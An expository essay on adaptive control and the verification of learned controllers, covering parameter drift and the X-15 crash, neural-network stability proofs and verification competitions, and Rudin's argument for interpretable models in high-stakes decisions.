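Model-reference controllers and self-tuning regulators can handle plants with more stages between input and output, but the designer has to know how many. The standard proofs for both designs also require a limit on the plant's overall complexity. These are strong assumptions for a method meant to deal with ignorance, because they allow only the values of certain constants to be unknown, not the form of the equations.

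### When the parameters converge to the truth

A controller can often do its job perfectly with the wrong parameters. Suppose a plant's output at each step is

yₜ₊₁ = 2yₜ + uₜ,

and the controller applies uₜ = −θ₁yₜ + θ₂r, where r is the target for the next step. The correct values are θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 1, which make the next output exactly r. If the target is always 1, however, θ₁ = 2.5 and θ₂ = 1.5 also bring the output to 1 and keep it there, as do many other pairs in which θ₁ is larger than θ₂ by 1. Once the output has settled, the data can't distinguish between them. If the target alternates between 1 and 2, only the correct pair produces no errors.

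*Persistent excitation* is the general condition for telling parameters apart. Let φ be the list of signals that the parameters multiply, here −y and r. For every possible direction, written as a list w of the same length whose squares add up to 1, the signals must satisfy

∫(w·φ)² dt ≥ α

over every time window of some fixed length T, with the same positive α each time. (For a system that runs in steps, a sum replaces the integral.) In other words, the signals must keep varying in every direction and must never stop. With a constant target, φ settles at (−1, 1), and the integral is zero in the direction at right angles to it. This is the direction in which θ₁ and θ₂ rise together. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that, in the standard designs, persistent excitation is both necessary and sufficient for the parameters to converge to their true values when there are no disturbances.

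Good control tends to violate this condition. In the worked example, the controller drives x to zero, and a plant at rest gives no information about a. In 1960, Alexander Feldbaum described the resulting conflict as *dual control*. A controller has to probe the plant to learn about it and be cautious to keep it stable, and too much of either harms the other. For example, constantly moving an airliner's tail could improve the controller's parameter estimates but would make the flight uncomfortable for passengers.

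Annaswamy and Fradkov stress that the plant can follow its target without persistent excitation, so a controller can be safe before it has learned anything accurate. They regard this as essential for real-time decisions. It also means that following the target is not evidence of a correct internal model, just as the bracket-classifying networks of Li and colleagues could score at least 99% with either of two rules.

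Wrong parameters can make the system unstable later. In the example with the target of 1, small disturbances can slowly push θ₁ and θ₂ upwards together without any visible effect on the output, so someone watching the output would see no warning. Once θ₁ passes 3, each error produces a larger one in the opposite direction, and the output suddenly starts to swing. The swings provide the varied data that was missing, so the controller corrects its parameters and the output settles until they drift again. Engineers call this *bursting*, and it occurs when there are disturbances but no persistent excitation.

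### A small disturbance and a short delay

The worked example fails in a similar way if a constant force d, such as a steady wind, acts on the plant:

x′ = (a − k)x + d.

V′ is now −x² + dx, which is negative when x is large but positive when x is between zero and d. The proof therefore fails when the controller is doing well. *Evolution of adaptive learning for nonlinear dynamic systems* (2022), a survey of adaptive control in robotics, explains that the same problem occurs in model-reference control. The tracking error stays within a fixed limit, but inside that limit nothing stops the parameters from growing.

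In the example they do grow. For a large gain, the state settles close to d/(k − a), so

k′ ≈ d²/(k − a)² and k ≈ a + (3d²t)^(1/3).

The gain rises for ever, as the cube root of time. With a = 3 and d = 1, measuring time in seconds:

| Time | Gain | State |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 25 | 0.045 |
| 1 day | 67 | 0.016 |
| 24 days | 187 | 0.005 |

Judged by the size of x alone, performance keeps improving.

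If the equation for the plant were exact, the rising gain would do no harm. But suppose that the controller's signal passes through an amplifier and a motor, each of which takes about a hundredth of a second to respond. An engineer might reasonably leave such short lags out of the model. With a fixed gain k, the behaviour of the complete loop depends on the roots of

(s − 3)(0.01s + 1)² + k = 0.

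The loop is stable if every root has a negative real part, and the standard test for this gives 3 < k < 188.2. Below this range the gain is too low to stabilize the plant, and above it the controller overcorrects before its earlier corrections have taken effect. The gain passes the upper limit after about three and a half weeks. The system then starts to oscillate about 15 times a second, and because x² is now large, the gain rises even faster and can't come back down, since k′ is never negative.

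A week-long test would not have revealed the failure. With a disturbance a tenth as large, the failure would still occur, but it would take 100 times as long, more than six years.

### The counterexamples of Rohrs and colleagues

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that the leading methods of the time had this weakness. Their plant was meant to look like a simple one with a single stage,

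2/(s + 1),

in the notation engineers use for linear systems. The real plant had an additional part, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which responds much faster and which the designer was supposed not to know about. With a fixed controller this would have been an easy plant. It is stable with any feedback gain from zero up to about 17, and the simulations started at 0.65.

Rohrs and colleagues found two ways adaptation could make the system unstable. In one, the command oscillates at 16.1 radians per second. At this frequency, the known and neglected parts of the plant together delay the response by half a cycle, so corrections arrive with the wrong sign and reinforce the error. The output and the gains grew until the system failed. When the command oscillated half as fast, the system stayed stable.

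The other is more worrying because it needs no special frequency. A steady command and a small oscillating disturbance produced an output that seemed to settle, while one of the gains drifted until the loop went unstable. A constant disturbance had the same effect but had to be larger to cause failure within a similar time. Rohrs and colleagues write that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output. They concluded that any persistent disturbance, however small, would eventually destabilise the system, and that existing adaptive methods could not be "used with confidence in practical designs".

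The earlier stability proofs were correct, but they assumed that the designer knew the number of stages in the plant and that nothing disturbed it. Neither was true in the simulations. Every physical machine has some neglected fast dynamics and some disturbance, so the criticism applied to practically any real use. When Rohrs and colleagues (1985) published the work in a journal, the editor noted that it had already caused years of discussion and added a commentary by Karl Åström, a pioneer of self-tuning regulators. Anderson describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. If so, it went too far, because the failure depends on a gain that can drift without limit, and designers can prevent this drift.

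### Dead zones, leakage and projection

The repairs of the 1980s change the adaptation rule so that small, persistent errors can't push the parameters indefinitely:

- A *dead zone* stops adaptation while the error is below a chosen threshold.
- *Leakage*, also called the sigma modification, makes the parameters decay slowly. In the example, the rule becomes k′ = x² − σk, with a small positive σ.
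- *Projection* keeps the parameters inside a region that the designer chooses in advance.

They give the following final values in the worked example, where a = 3, x(0) = 1 and k(0) = 0. The dead zone is 0.1, σ is 0.01, and projection limits the gain to 20.

| Rule | No disturbance: gain, state | Disturbance of 1: gain, state |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.16, 0 | no limit, approaches 0 |
| Dead zone | 6.16, 0 | 13, 0.10 |
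| Leakage | 3, 0.17 | 6.8, 0.26 |
| Projection | 6.16, 0 | 20, 0.06 |

All three keep the gain far below 188, where the neglected lags would become dangerous, but the state no longer approaches zero when there is a disturbance. Each also requires some judgement about things the designer may not know. A dead zone of 0.1 keeps the gain below 188 only if the disturbance is smaller than about 18.5, and a limit of 20 on the gain is useless if *a* turns out to be 25. *Evolution of adaptive learning for nonlinear dynamic systems* notes that such modifications often need limits on the parameters or disturbances to be known in advance, and tend to improve robustness but reduce performance.

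Leakage can be used without knowing the size of the disturbance, but it does harm even when there is no disturbance. The gain decays until it is only just large enough to stop the state from growing, and the state stays at √(σa) instead of going to zero. The final gain equals a, so the controller has identified the plant exactly, yet it controls the plant worse than it would without leakage. Mareels and colleagues also simulated a plant that was stable by itself. With leakage, it ended up oscillating permanently, and they remark that no control would have been better.

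Polderman and Mareels, in *Two scale high gain adaptive control*, proposed a more elaborate rule to avoid this. The gain can only increase, and stops increasing when x² is less than σk. The controller also adds a small extra gain between 0 and 1, which it changes whenever the total squared error since the last change passes a threshold. This prevents the gain from getting stuck at a value that produces a permanent oscillation. They proved that the state goes to zero without disturbances and stays bounded with them. Their proof still excludes plants with additional stages between input and output, such as the two short lags.

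Neglected dynamics are harder to handle than disturbances because the error they cause depends on what the controller does. Ioannou and Kokotovic, in *Singular Perturbations and Robust Redesign of Adaptive Control*, gave a weaker guarantee. If the system starts within a certain region, its signals end up in a set around the desired behaviour, whose size depends partly on the neglected dynamics. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, later used projection to remove the restriction on the starting point, but only for linear plants whose sensors measure every state variable. An MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, describes finding practically useful safety margins for adaptive systems as a long-standing open problem and solves it for the same kind of plant.

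### The X-15 crash

The best-known failure of an adaptive controller happened before most of this theory existed. Of the three X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft, only the X-15-3 had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 went out of control at about 230,000 feet and close to five times the speed of sound, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a later study in NASA's archive. The pilot, Michael Adams, died.

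In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reconstructed how the MH-96 worked. Its designers wanted the gains to be as high as possible at every speed and altitude. The controller monitored its output for oscillations at around 0.5 cycles per second, the frequency at which the designers expected instability to appear first. If the oscillations exceeded a threshold, it lowered the gains; otherwise it raised them. The controller had no stability proof, but it worked well for years. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two aircraft, especially during re-entry, when flight conditions changed fastest.

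On the last flight, an electrical disturbance at 85,000 feet slightly degraded control. The aircraft's nose drifted off course, and at the peak of 266,000 feet it pointed 15 degrees to the right. The drift continued until the aircraft was flying sideways, and it went into a spin. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet but was then diving upside down. The MH-96 then began to oscillate, which prevented him from recovering from the dive, and the aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet.

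Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft and the controller, and modelled the electrical problem as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface that handles both pitch and roll. The simulated aircraft drifted off course, spun, dived and developed the oscillation in its gains. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive rocking of the wings early in the flight or Adams's recovery from the spin. They attributed the recovery to techniques that their simulated controller could not perform. They concluded that the failure had changed the aircraft so much that no gains available to the MH-96 could save it.

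They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern model-reference controller. Their equations for the aircraft included an unknown loss of control effectiveness and the known limits on how far the control surfaces can move. The controller adapted only to error that those limits did not cause. They derived its adaptation rule from a stability proof. In the same simulated failure, the aircraft recovered and completed the manoeuvre.

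The evidence doesn't support Dydek and colleagues' conclusion that all 200 flights would have been safe with such a controller, "without a single exception". They had no recorded flight data from the crash, so the 80% loss is a plausible guess at what went wrong. They also designed the new controller for the kind of failure they then simulated. Its design uses linear approximations of the aircraft's behaviour around selected flight conditions, and a spin at five times the speed of sound may be far from all of those conditions. The simulation does show that a controller with a proof can handle a failure that a controller without one could not, if the designers allowed for that kind of failure in their equations.

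## Can such proofs be given for neural networks?

Researchers have proved stability for several kinds of control system that contain neural networks, including a drone flying in strong wind. These proofs work either because only a small part of the network changes during use, or because the finished network is small enough for a computer to check. Language models are far too large for the same methods. Nobody can write down a formula for what a language model is supposed to do, either, and this would remain a difficulty even with unlimited computing power.

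### What the classical proofs rely on

Proofs for adaptive controllers rely on four things. The designer knows the form of the plant's equations and lacks only some constants. The adjustable parameters enter those equations linearly. The controller can measure its error while it runs, and the goal is an equation, such as "the error goes to zero". Deep networks have some of these properties in some uses:

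| | Classical adaptive controller | Deep network that flies a drone | Language model that answers questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the plant | known | mostly known, apart from effects such as wind | unknown, since the "plant" is the reader and whatever the reader does next |
| Linear parameters | all | only the last layer | only the last layer |
| Error measurable in use | yes | yes, the distance from the planned path | rarely, since there is usually no correct answer to compare with |
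| Goal as an equation | yes | yes | only for substitutes, such as predicting the next token |

Linearity matters because it lets the unknown terms cancel, as they did in the proof for x′ = ax + u. There, x′ changed in proportion to the error in the gain, so one adjustment rule worked for every value of a.

In a network with several layers, the effect of a wrong weight is not proportional to the error in it. For example, if a neuron computes max(0, wx) and w is −1 when it should be 1, the neuron outputs 0 instead of x for any positive x. A small change to w leaves the output at 0, so the gradient is zero and w never changes, however large the error is.

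### Networks that learn while they control

In the 1990s, control engineers found proofs for such networks by assuming that the weights start out nearly right. Chen and Khalil (1995), in *Adaptive Control of a Class of Nonlinear Discrete-Time Systems Using Neural Networks*, considered plants of the form

y(k + d) = f(x) + g(x)u,

where x is a list of recent inputs and outputs, u is the current input and d is a known delay. If the designer knew the functions f and g, the input u = (r − f(x))/g(x) would bring the output exactly to the target r after d steps. Chen and Khalil's controller uses two neural networks in place of f and g, and adjusts their weights by gradient steps with a dead zone. They proved that the tracking error eventually shrinks to the size of the dead zone, under these main assumptions:

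- g(x) stays away from zero, so the input always has an effect.
- If something held the output at zero, the rest of the plant would settle down by itself.
- Some setting of the weights makes the networks match f and g closely throughout the region where the plant operates.
- The starting weights are close enough to that setting.

The third assumption rests on theorems that a network with enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, but these theorems don't give the number of neurons or the weights. The fourth assumption lets the classical argument work with a small remainder, because a network is almost linear in its weights near the correct setting. Nobody knows the correct weights, so nobody can check whether the starting weights are close to them. The theorem also guarantees that some distance is close enough but doesn't give that distance.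 Chen and Liu (1994), in *Adaptively Controlling Nonlinear Continuous-Time Systems Using Multilayer Neural Networks*, needed the same kind of assumption for continuous-time plants. Frank Lewis and colleagues instead added a form of leakage to the weight updates and an extra control signal to counteract the network's errors.

Such proofs also risk circular reasoning, because the approximation is good only inside a bounded region, and the plant stays in that region only if the controller works. Chen and Khalil proved that the plant never leaves the region if the approximation and the starting weights are good enough. In *Adaptive Neural Control with Desired Approximation*, Sun and Zou (2025) avoid the problem by giving the network the desired state as input instead of the actual state. The designer chooses the desired path and so knows its range in advance.

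### Neural-Fly

O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, used a deep network but adjusted only parameters that enter linearly. They wrote the unknown force of the air on a drone as φa. Here φ is the output of a deep network that receives the drone's motion, and a is a list of 12 coefficients that depend on the wind. The method has three steps:

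1. Fly the drone for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from 0 to 22 km/h, and record the force that the standard equations of motion don't account for.
2. Train φ so that, for each wind, some choice of a fits the recorded force. A second network tries to guess the wind from φ, and training penalises φ when the guess is right. This pushes information about the wind into a.
3. Freeze φ. During flight, update only a, using both the position error and the error in the predicted force.

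They then had the drone repeat a figure of eight, 2.5 metres wide, about every six seconds. These are its average distances from the planned path, in centimetres:

| Controller | No wind | 30.6 km/h | 43.6 km/h | Varying, 22 to 39 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional nonlinear | 10.8 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 adaptive | 4.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI (estimates the force directly) | 6.3 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
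| Neural-Fly with constant φ | 5.0 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly with φ learned on another drone | 3.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

The training data contained no wind above 22 km/h, so the last three columns test the method on conditions outside that data. In a lighter wind, the 85-centimetre-wide drone also flew through gates 110 centimetres wide.

O'Connell and colleagues proved that the position error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than the maximum over time of

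C₁‖d‖ + C₂‖ε‖ + C₃(λ‖a‖ + ‖a′‖).

In this formula, d is the part of the force that no choice of coefficients can reproduce, ε is measurement noise, λ is the rate of leakage, and a′ is how fast the correct coefficients change with the wind. The leakage makes persistent excitation unnecessary, but it adds the term λ‖a‖ to the formula.

The proof treats φ as a black box and also covers the version in which φ is constant and has learned nothing. It therefore doesn't explain why learning reduces the error in varying wind from 12.1 to 6.9 centimetres, except that d is presumably smaller. No one knows d for a new wind before the flight, so the theorem guarantees that the error stays limited but doesn't give the limit in centimetres. When O'Connell and colleagues plotted the coefficients a, those for similar wind speeds lay close together, which is some evidence of what a represents. They didn't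 investigate how the neurons in φ compute the force.

The theorem also assumes that the control force acts as commanded. O'Connell and colleagues measured delays of 15 to 30 milliseconds from computing and communication, and say flight near the motors' limits needs further research. Ignoring such delays and limits caused many of the failures of classical adaptive control.

### Reinforcement learning

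Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) traces the field to an algorithm that came from the study of neural networks and was soon connected to adaptive control by researchers. Annaswamy and Fradkov regard reinforcement learning and adaptive control as complementary.

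Adaptive control and reinforcement learning start from different assumptions. In adaptive control, the designer usually knows the machine's equations apart from some constants, and the controller has to work the first time it runs on the real machine. The main theorems therefore guarantee that nothing grows without limit while the controller is learning. Reinforcement learning can start with no equations at all, but it usually needs a great many trials, often in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. Its classical theorems are about eventually finding the actions with the highest expected reward. The best-known ones apply to tables that list every situation separately, and they require the learner to keep trying every action in every situation. This requirement resembles persistent excitation but is far more demanding, and no drone could meet it safely in the air.

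A controller can also earn a high average reward and still cause rare disasters. A guarantee for a deep network trained this way usually has to come from examining the finished controller.

### Learned Lyapunov functions

Once the weights are fixed after training, the controller and the plant together form an ordinary system, x(t + 1) = g(x(t)), and a Lyapunov function can prove it stable. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) notes that engineers usually construct these functions by hand from physical quantities such as energy. With a neural controller, there may be no obvious energy to use, so researchers train a second network to serve as the Lyapunov function.

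Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to check the result. Suppose V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The engineer chooses a box B of states around the target and a level ρ, and a computer must show that every state x in the box satisfies at least one of two conditions:

- V(x) ≥ ρ; or
- the next state g(x) is also in the box, and V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x).

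If this holds, a system that starts in the box with V below ρ can never leave that region, because each step keeps it in the box and lowers V. With κ = 0.1, V falls below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps.

Testing a million states wouldn't prove this, because the condition could fail between them. The verification program alpha-beta-CROWN instead calculates limits on a function over a whole box at once. As a small example, suppose we want to show that

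y = 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

is positive for every x between −1 and 1. Each maximum is at most 1, so a crude calculation gives y ≥ 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which proves nothing. One remedy is to split the range at zero. On each half, one of the two neurons is off, so y ≥ 0.5. A better remedy is to limit each neuron by a straight line instead of a constant. Between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel when we add the lines, which gives y ≥ 0.5 without any splitting. The program combines both methods, and uses a graphics processor to examine tens of thousands of boxes at a time.

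Researchers have so far verified only small systems in this way. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest in which programs must prove a stated property of a network or find a counterexample. One task concerns a drone that moves in a vertical plane, with six state variables and a network with 275 parameters. The two best programs settled all 80 questions about it, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, while no other program settled more than nine. Another task contains safety certificates for systems with two to six state variables and networks of up to about 4,000 parameters.

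The number of state variables is a more serious obstacle than the number of weights. If a proof divides the range of each variable into ten slices, six variables produce a million boxes and twelve produce a trillion. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports successful tests on six systems, but describes very high-dimensional systems as a fundamental challenge for the same reason. One way around this is to divide a large system into parts. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) uses a separate Lyapunov network for each member of a group and sets conditions on how strongly the members influence each other.

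AI can also help with the proofs. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) combined a language model with formal checking and verified 22 certificates out of 81 that a method based only on conventional solvers had left unresolved. The language model's mistakes do not make the result unsafe, because a separate program checks its output.

In the drone task, the plant is a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's equations of motion. The proof is about this imitation, so a real drone could behave differently. Even a proof about the exact plant wouldn't explain the controller. It would show that the drone returns to its target from everywhere in the region, but it wouldn't show what any neuron does, and many other sets of weights could pass the same check. Engineers can therefore understand one aspect of the whole loop's behaviour very well while understanding almost nothing about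 the network inside it.

### Larger networks and smaller claims

Verifiers can handle much larger networks if the property is more modest. The usual one is *local robustness*, which means that a network gives the same answer for every image that differs from a particular photograph by at most ε at each point. These are some results from the 2026 competition, where a program settles a question by finding either a proof or a counterexample:

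| Network | Parameters | Questions | Settled by the best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Camera-based aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 60 | 100% |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of the questions about it involve changing only one pixel. Transformers are harder to prove things about because they contain more kinds of non-linear step. The two image transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 100,000 times as many parameters as the larger of these.

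Engineers can make verification easier by training networks for it, but this makes the networks less accurate. In one set of tests on small colour photographs, a network trained for robustness was right 83.5% of the time. A verifier could guarantee a correct answer for only 66.0% of the photographs when each pixel could change by less than 1% of the full brightness range. A network trained for changes of about 3% was right 57.2% of the time, and the verifier could guarantee a correct answer for 35.5% of the photographs when each pixel could change by that much. Across six such networks, 5% of the verification questions were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds each.

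The verifiers are themselves programs and can contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues list one incorrect or unsupported result for the winning program and 94 for the one in fourth place. They list none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, although its developers built it in two months, mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8. The organisers hope to eventually require every program to produce a proof that others can check independently.

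### The missing specification

Local robustness is a substitute for what people want, which is a network that recognises cats in all photographs of cats. Nobody can write that requirement as a formula about the brightness of each pixel. The verifier therefore starts from a photograph that a person has labelled and checks only images very close to it. A classifier could pass this test even if it recognised cats by the sofas they sit on.

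In the competition's taxiing task, the real controller steers an aircraft using a camera, and nobody has an equation for every image the camera might capture. The competition uses a combined network from earlier research, in which a second network generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and passes it to the controller. This reduces the input to four numbers, so a verifier can check that the controller's output stays within a stated range for all possible values of those numbers. But the proof covers only images that the second network can produce, which excludes any puddle or shadow it never learned to generate.

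Proofs about language are harder still. The sentence classifiers in the competition are meant for uses such as recognising when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. To pose a mathematical question, the designers reworded each sentence in many ways without changing its meaning, and used a language model to convert each version into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contained all the lists, and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in it. The best programs found 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. However, a counterexample may be a list of numbers that no sentence produces, and a proof covers neither rewordings that fall outside the box nor the language model that converts the sentences.

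Some requirements for a chatbot are easy to state exactly, such as never printing a certain password or always producing a valid computer file. Engineers can enforce many of these with a simple program that checks the output, without proving anything about the model's weights.

Honesty is different because it depends on whether the speaker believes the answer, not on whether the answer is true. A formula for honesty would have to refer to what the model internally treats as true, so someone would first have to find out how the model represents that. A proof of honesty would therefore need part of the explanation that a stability proof doesn't need. Helpfulness depends on what the user wants, which varies from person to person and which users often don't state.

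One could replace the missing formula with a second network that scores answers for honesty. "The score is above 0.9" is an inequality, and a powerful enough verifier could in principle prove it for a range of inputs. But this would prove something only about the scores. Someone would still have to show that the second network recognises honesty, including in answers unlike any it was trained on.

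## When does an interpretable model do as well?

When nobody can explain a neural network or prove that it behaves well, a model that people can read may be able to replace it. Such a model often predicts nearly as well when the data form a table with meaningful columns, such as age, income and blood pressure, but none comes close on photographs, recordings or text.

### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known critic of opaque models for decisions that seriously affect people's lives, such as bail, parole and medical treatment. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand, or that its owner keeps secret. Her argument has two premises and a conclusion:

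1. An explanation added to a black box afterwards can't be completely faithful to it.
2. The supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth, especially for tables of meaningful data.
3. So whoever wants to use a black box for such decisions should have to show that no readable model does as well.

The explanations Rudin discusses are usually second models, fitted to imitate a black box's outputs. If a readable imitation always agreed with the black box, it could replace it. So if a black box really is too complicated to read, any readable imitation must sometimes be wrong about its outputs. If the imitation is wrong in one case in ten, a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones.

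An imitation can also match a model's outputs while using different variables. In American crime data, race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a simple model could imitate a risk score quite well by using race, even if the score never does. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica overlooked this when it studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too.

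This premise is convincing for imitations but less so for mechanistic interpretability, because an explanation can be faithful without being complete. Llama 3.1 8B really uses the 200 neurons that control verb agreement, but they couldn't replace the whole model. Still, a defendant who wants to know the reason for a decision gains little from an explanation that covers only a small part of what the model does.

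Rudin suggests two ways to put the conclusion into law. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. She puts the burden on sellers because they profit from secrecy, while other people suffer from the wrong predictions. In 2018 she had not found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, but the applications she lists are in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where much of the data comes in tables. The weaker proposal makes sense even if interpretable models are sometimes less accurate, since a seller with a better model could publish the comparison.

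### Recidivism, credit and pneumonia

Rudin's main example is a list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release. An algorithm called CORELS learned it from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
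- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, for example, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS can rule out most without trying them, and it found the best list for these data in under a minute.

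The three rules have about the same rates of true and false alarms as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A short list is also easier to apply correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing a mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% for a form with three entries.

However, COMPAS is a model designed by experts, not a neural network or any other learned model. Rudin writes that its documentation suggests people could read it if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that secrecy didn't make COMPAS more accurate, but it doesn't rule out that a more complex model could be. Rudin's better evidence on complexity is that standard machine-learning methods also predict re-arrest no better than interpretable ones, however researchers define re-arrest. A readable rule can still be unfair, but anyone can see that this list predicts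 arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, whatever his record, and can object to it.

The credit case comes from a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted whether borrowers would repay, and then explain it. We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* recounts that one team broke the rules by submitting a readable model instead. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) describes the team's entry as a two-layer additive risk model, which turns groups of related features into partial scores and then combines those into one risk. Each of the 23 features already meant something to a lender. The team argued that an algorithm doesn't have to construct its own features from such data, so most algorithms perform almost equally well on it. The team's work earned FICO's recognition award,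 according to *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021).

In the pneumonia case, a readable model revealed a dangerous error. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network ranked patients best, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while logistic regression, a weighted sum, scored 0.77. But a program that learned readable rules from the same data produced a rule that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the rule to send such patients home could have killed them. The researchers couldn't tell what else the network had learned, so they chose logistic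 regression.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with an additive model, which has a separate curve for the effect of each feature. It did about as well as the opaque models they compared it with. Doctors could see the asthma effect in the model and remove it without retraining.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught this error, because the test patients had received the same special treatment. Correcting the model might even have lowered its score. Comparing accuracy alone can therefore underrate a readable model when it will be used under conditions that differ from those in the data. But the doctors noticed the asthma rule because they already knew that asthma is dangerous, and they might have accepted a false rule that sounded plausible.

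### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Rudin and her colleagues also have a mathematical argument for expecting simple models to do well. It starts from the observation that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people describe the same crime differently. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models f in a given class for which

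L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ,

where L is the average loss on the training data and θ is a small allowance. If the best model is wrong 20% of the time and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 21% of the time. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all the models in the class that belong to the set.

Suppose there are 100,000 possible models, 1% of them are good, and 526 of them are simple enough to read. If the simple ones were a random draw, the chance that at least one was good would be about 1 − 0.99⁵²⁶, or 99.5%, even if nobody had found it yet. If only one model in 10,000 were good, that chance would drop to about 5%.

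Real simple models are not a random draw, as Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge. Their more realistic theorem replaces the draw with three conditions:

- Every good complex model has a simple model close to it, meaning that their predictions differ by at most some small amount δ.
- The loss changes gradually, so that models with similar predictions have similar losses.
- The Rashomon set is large enough to contain whole neighbourhoods of models of size δ. Each separate neighbourhood then contributes at least one good simple model.

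The argument depends mainly on the requirement that a simple model lies close to every good complex one. This is plausible when a smooth curve for each feature can approximate a more jagged function, but implausible when a scoring table would have to approximate a network that recognises dogs. The paper acknowledges that most of its conditions are hard to verify in practice. As a rough test, it suggests running many different algorithms on the same data. If they do about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and searching for a simple model is probably worthwhile.

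Noise makes simple models more competitive. An outcome is noisy if the inputs don't determine it, as when a person's re-arrest depends on whether they happen to find a job. Suppose a complex model is wrong 2% of the time and a simple one 6%, and then chance reverses 30% of the outcomes. A model with error rate e now has the error rate

0.7e + 0.3(1 − e) = 0.3 + 0.4e,

which gives 30.8% for the complex model and 32.4% for the simple one. The gap has shrunk from 4 points to 1.6. It is also harder to detect. In a test on 1,000 people, the complex model's measured error rate would typically vary by about 0.4 points by chance without the noise, but by about 1.5 points with it.

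Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace how this affects the choice of a model:

1. Noise makes each model's loss more variable.
2. Models therefore do worse on new data than on the training data, because they have partly fitted accidents.
3. An analyst who checks performance on held-out data notices this and switches to a simpler class of models.
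4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is good, so there is more room to find one that is also readable.

They showed the last step on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. They also cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets are noisy.

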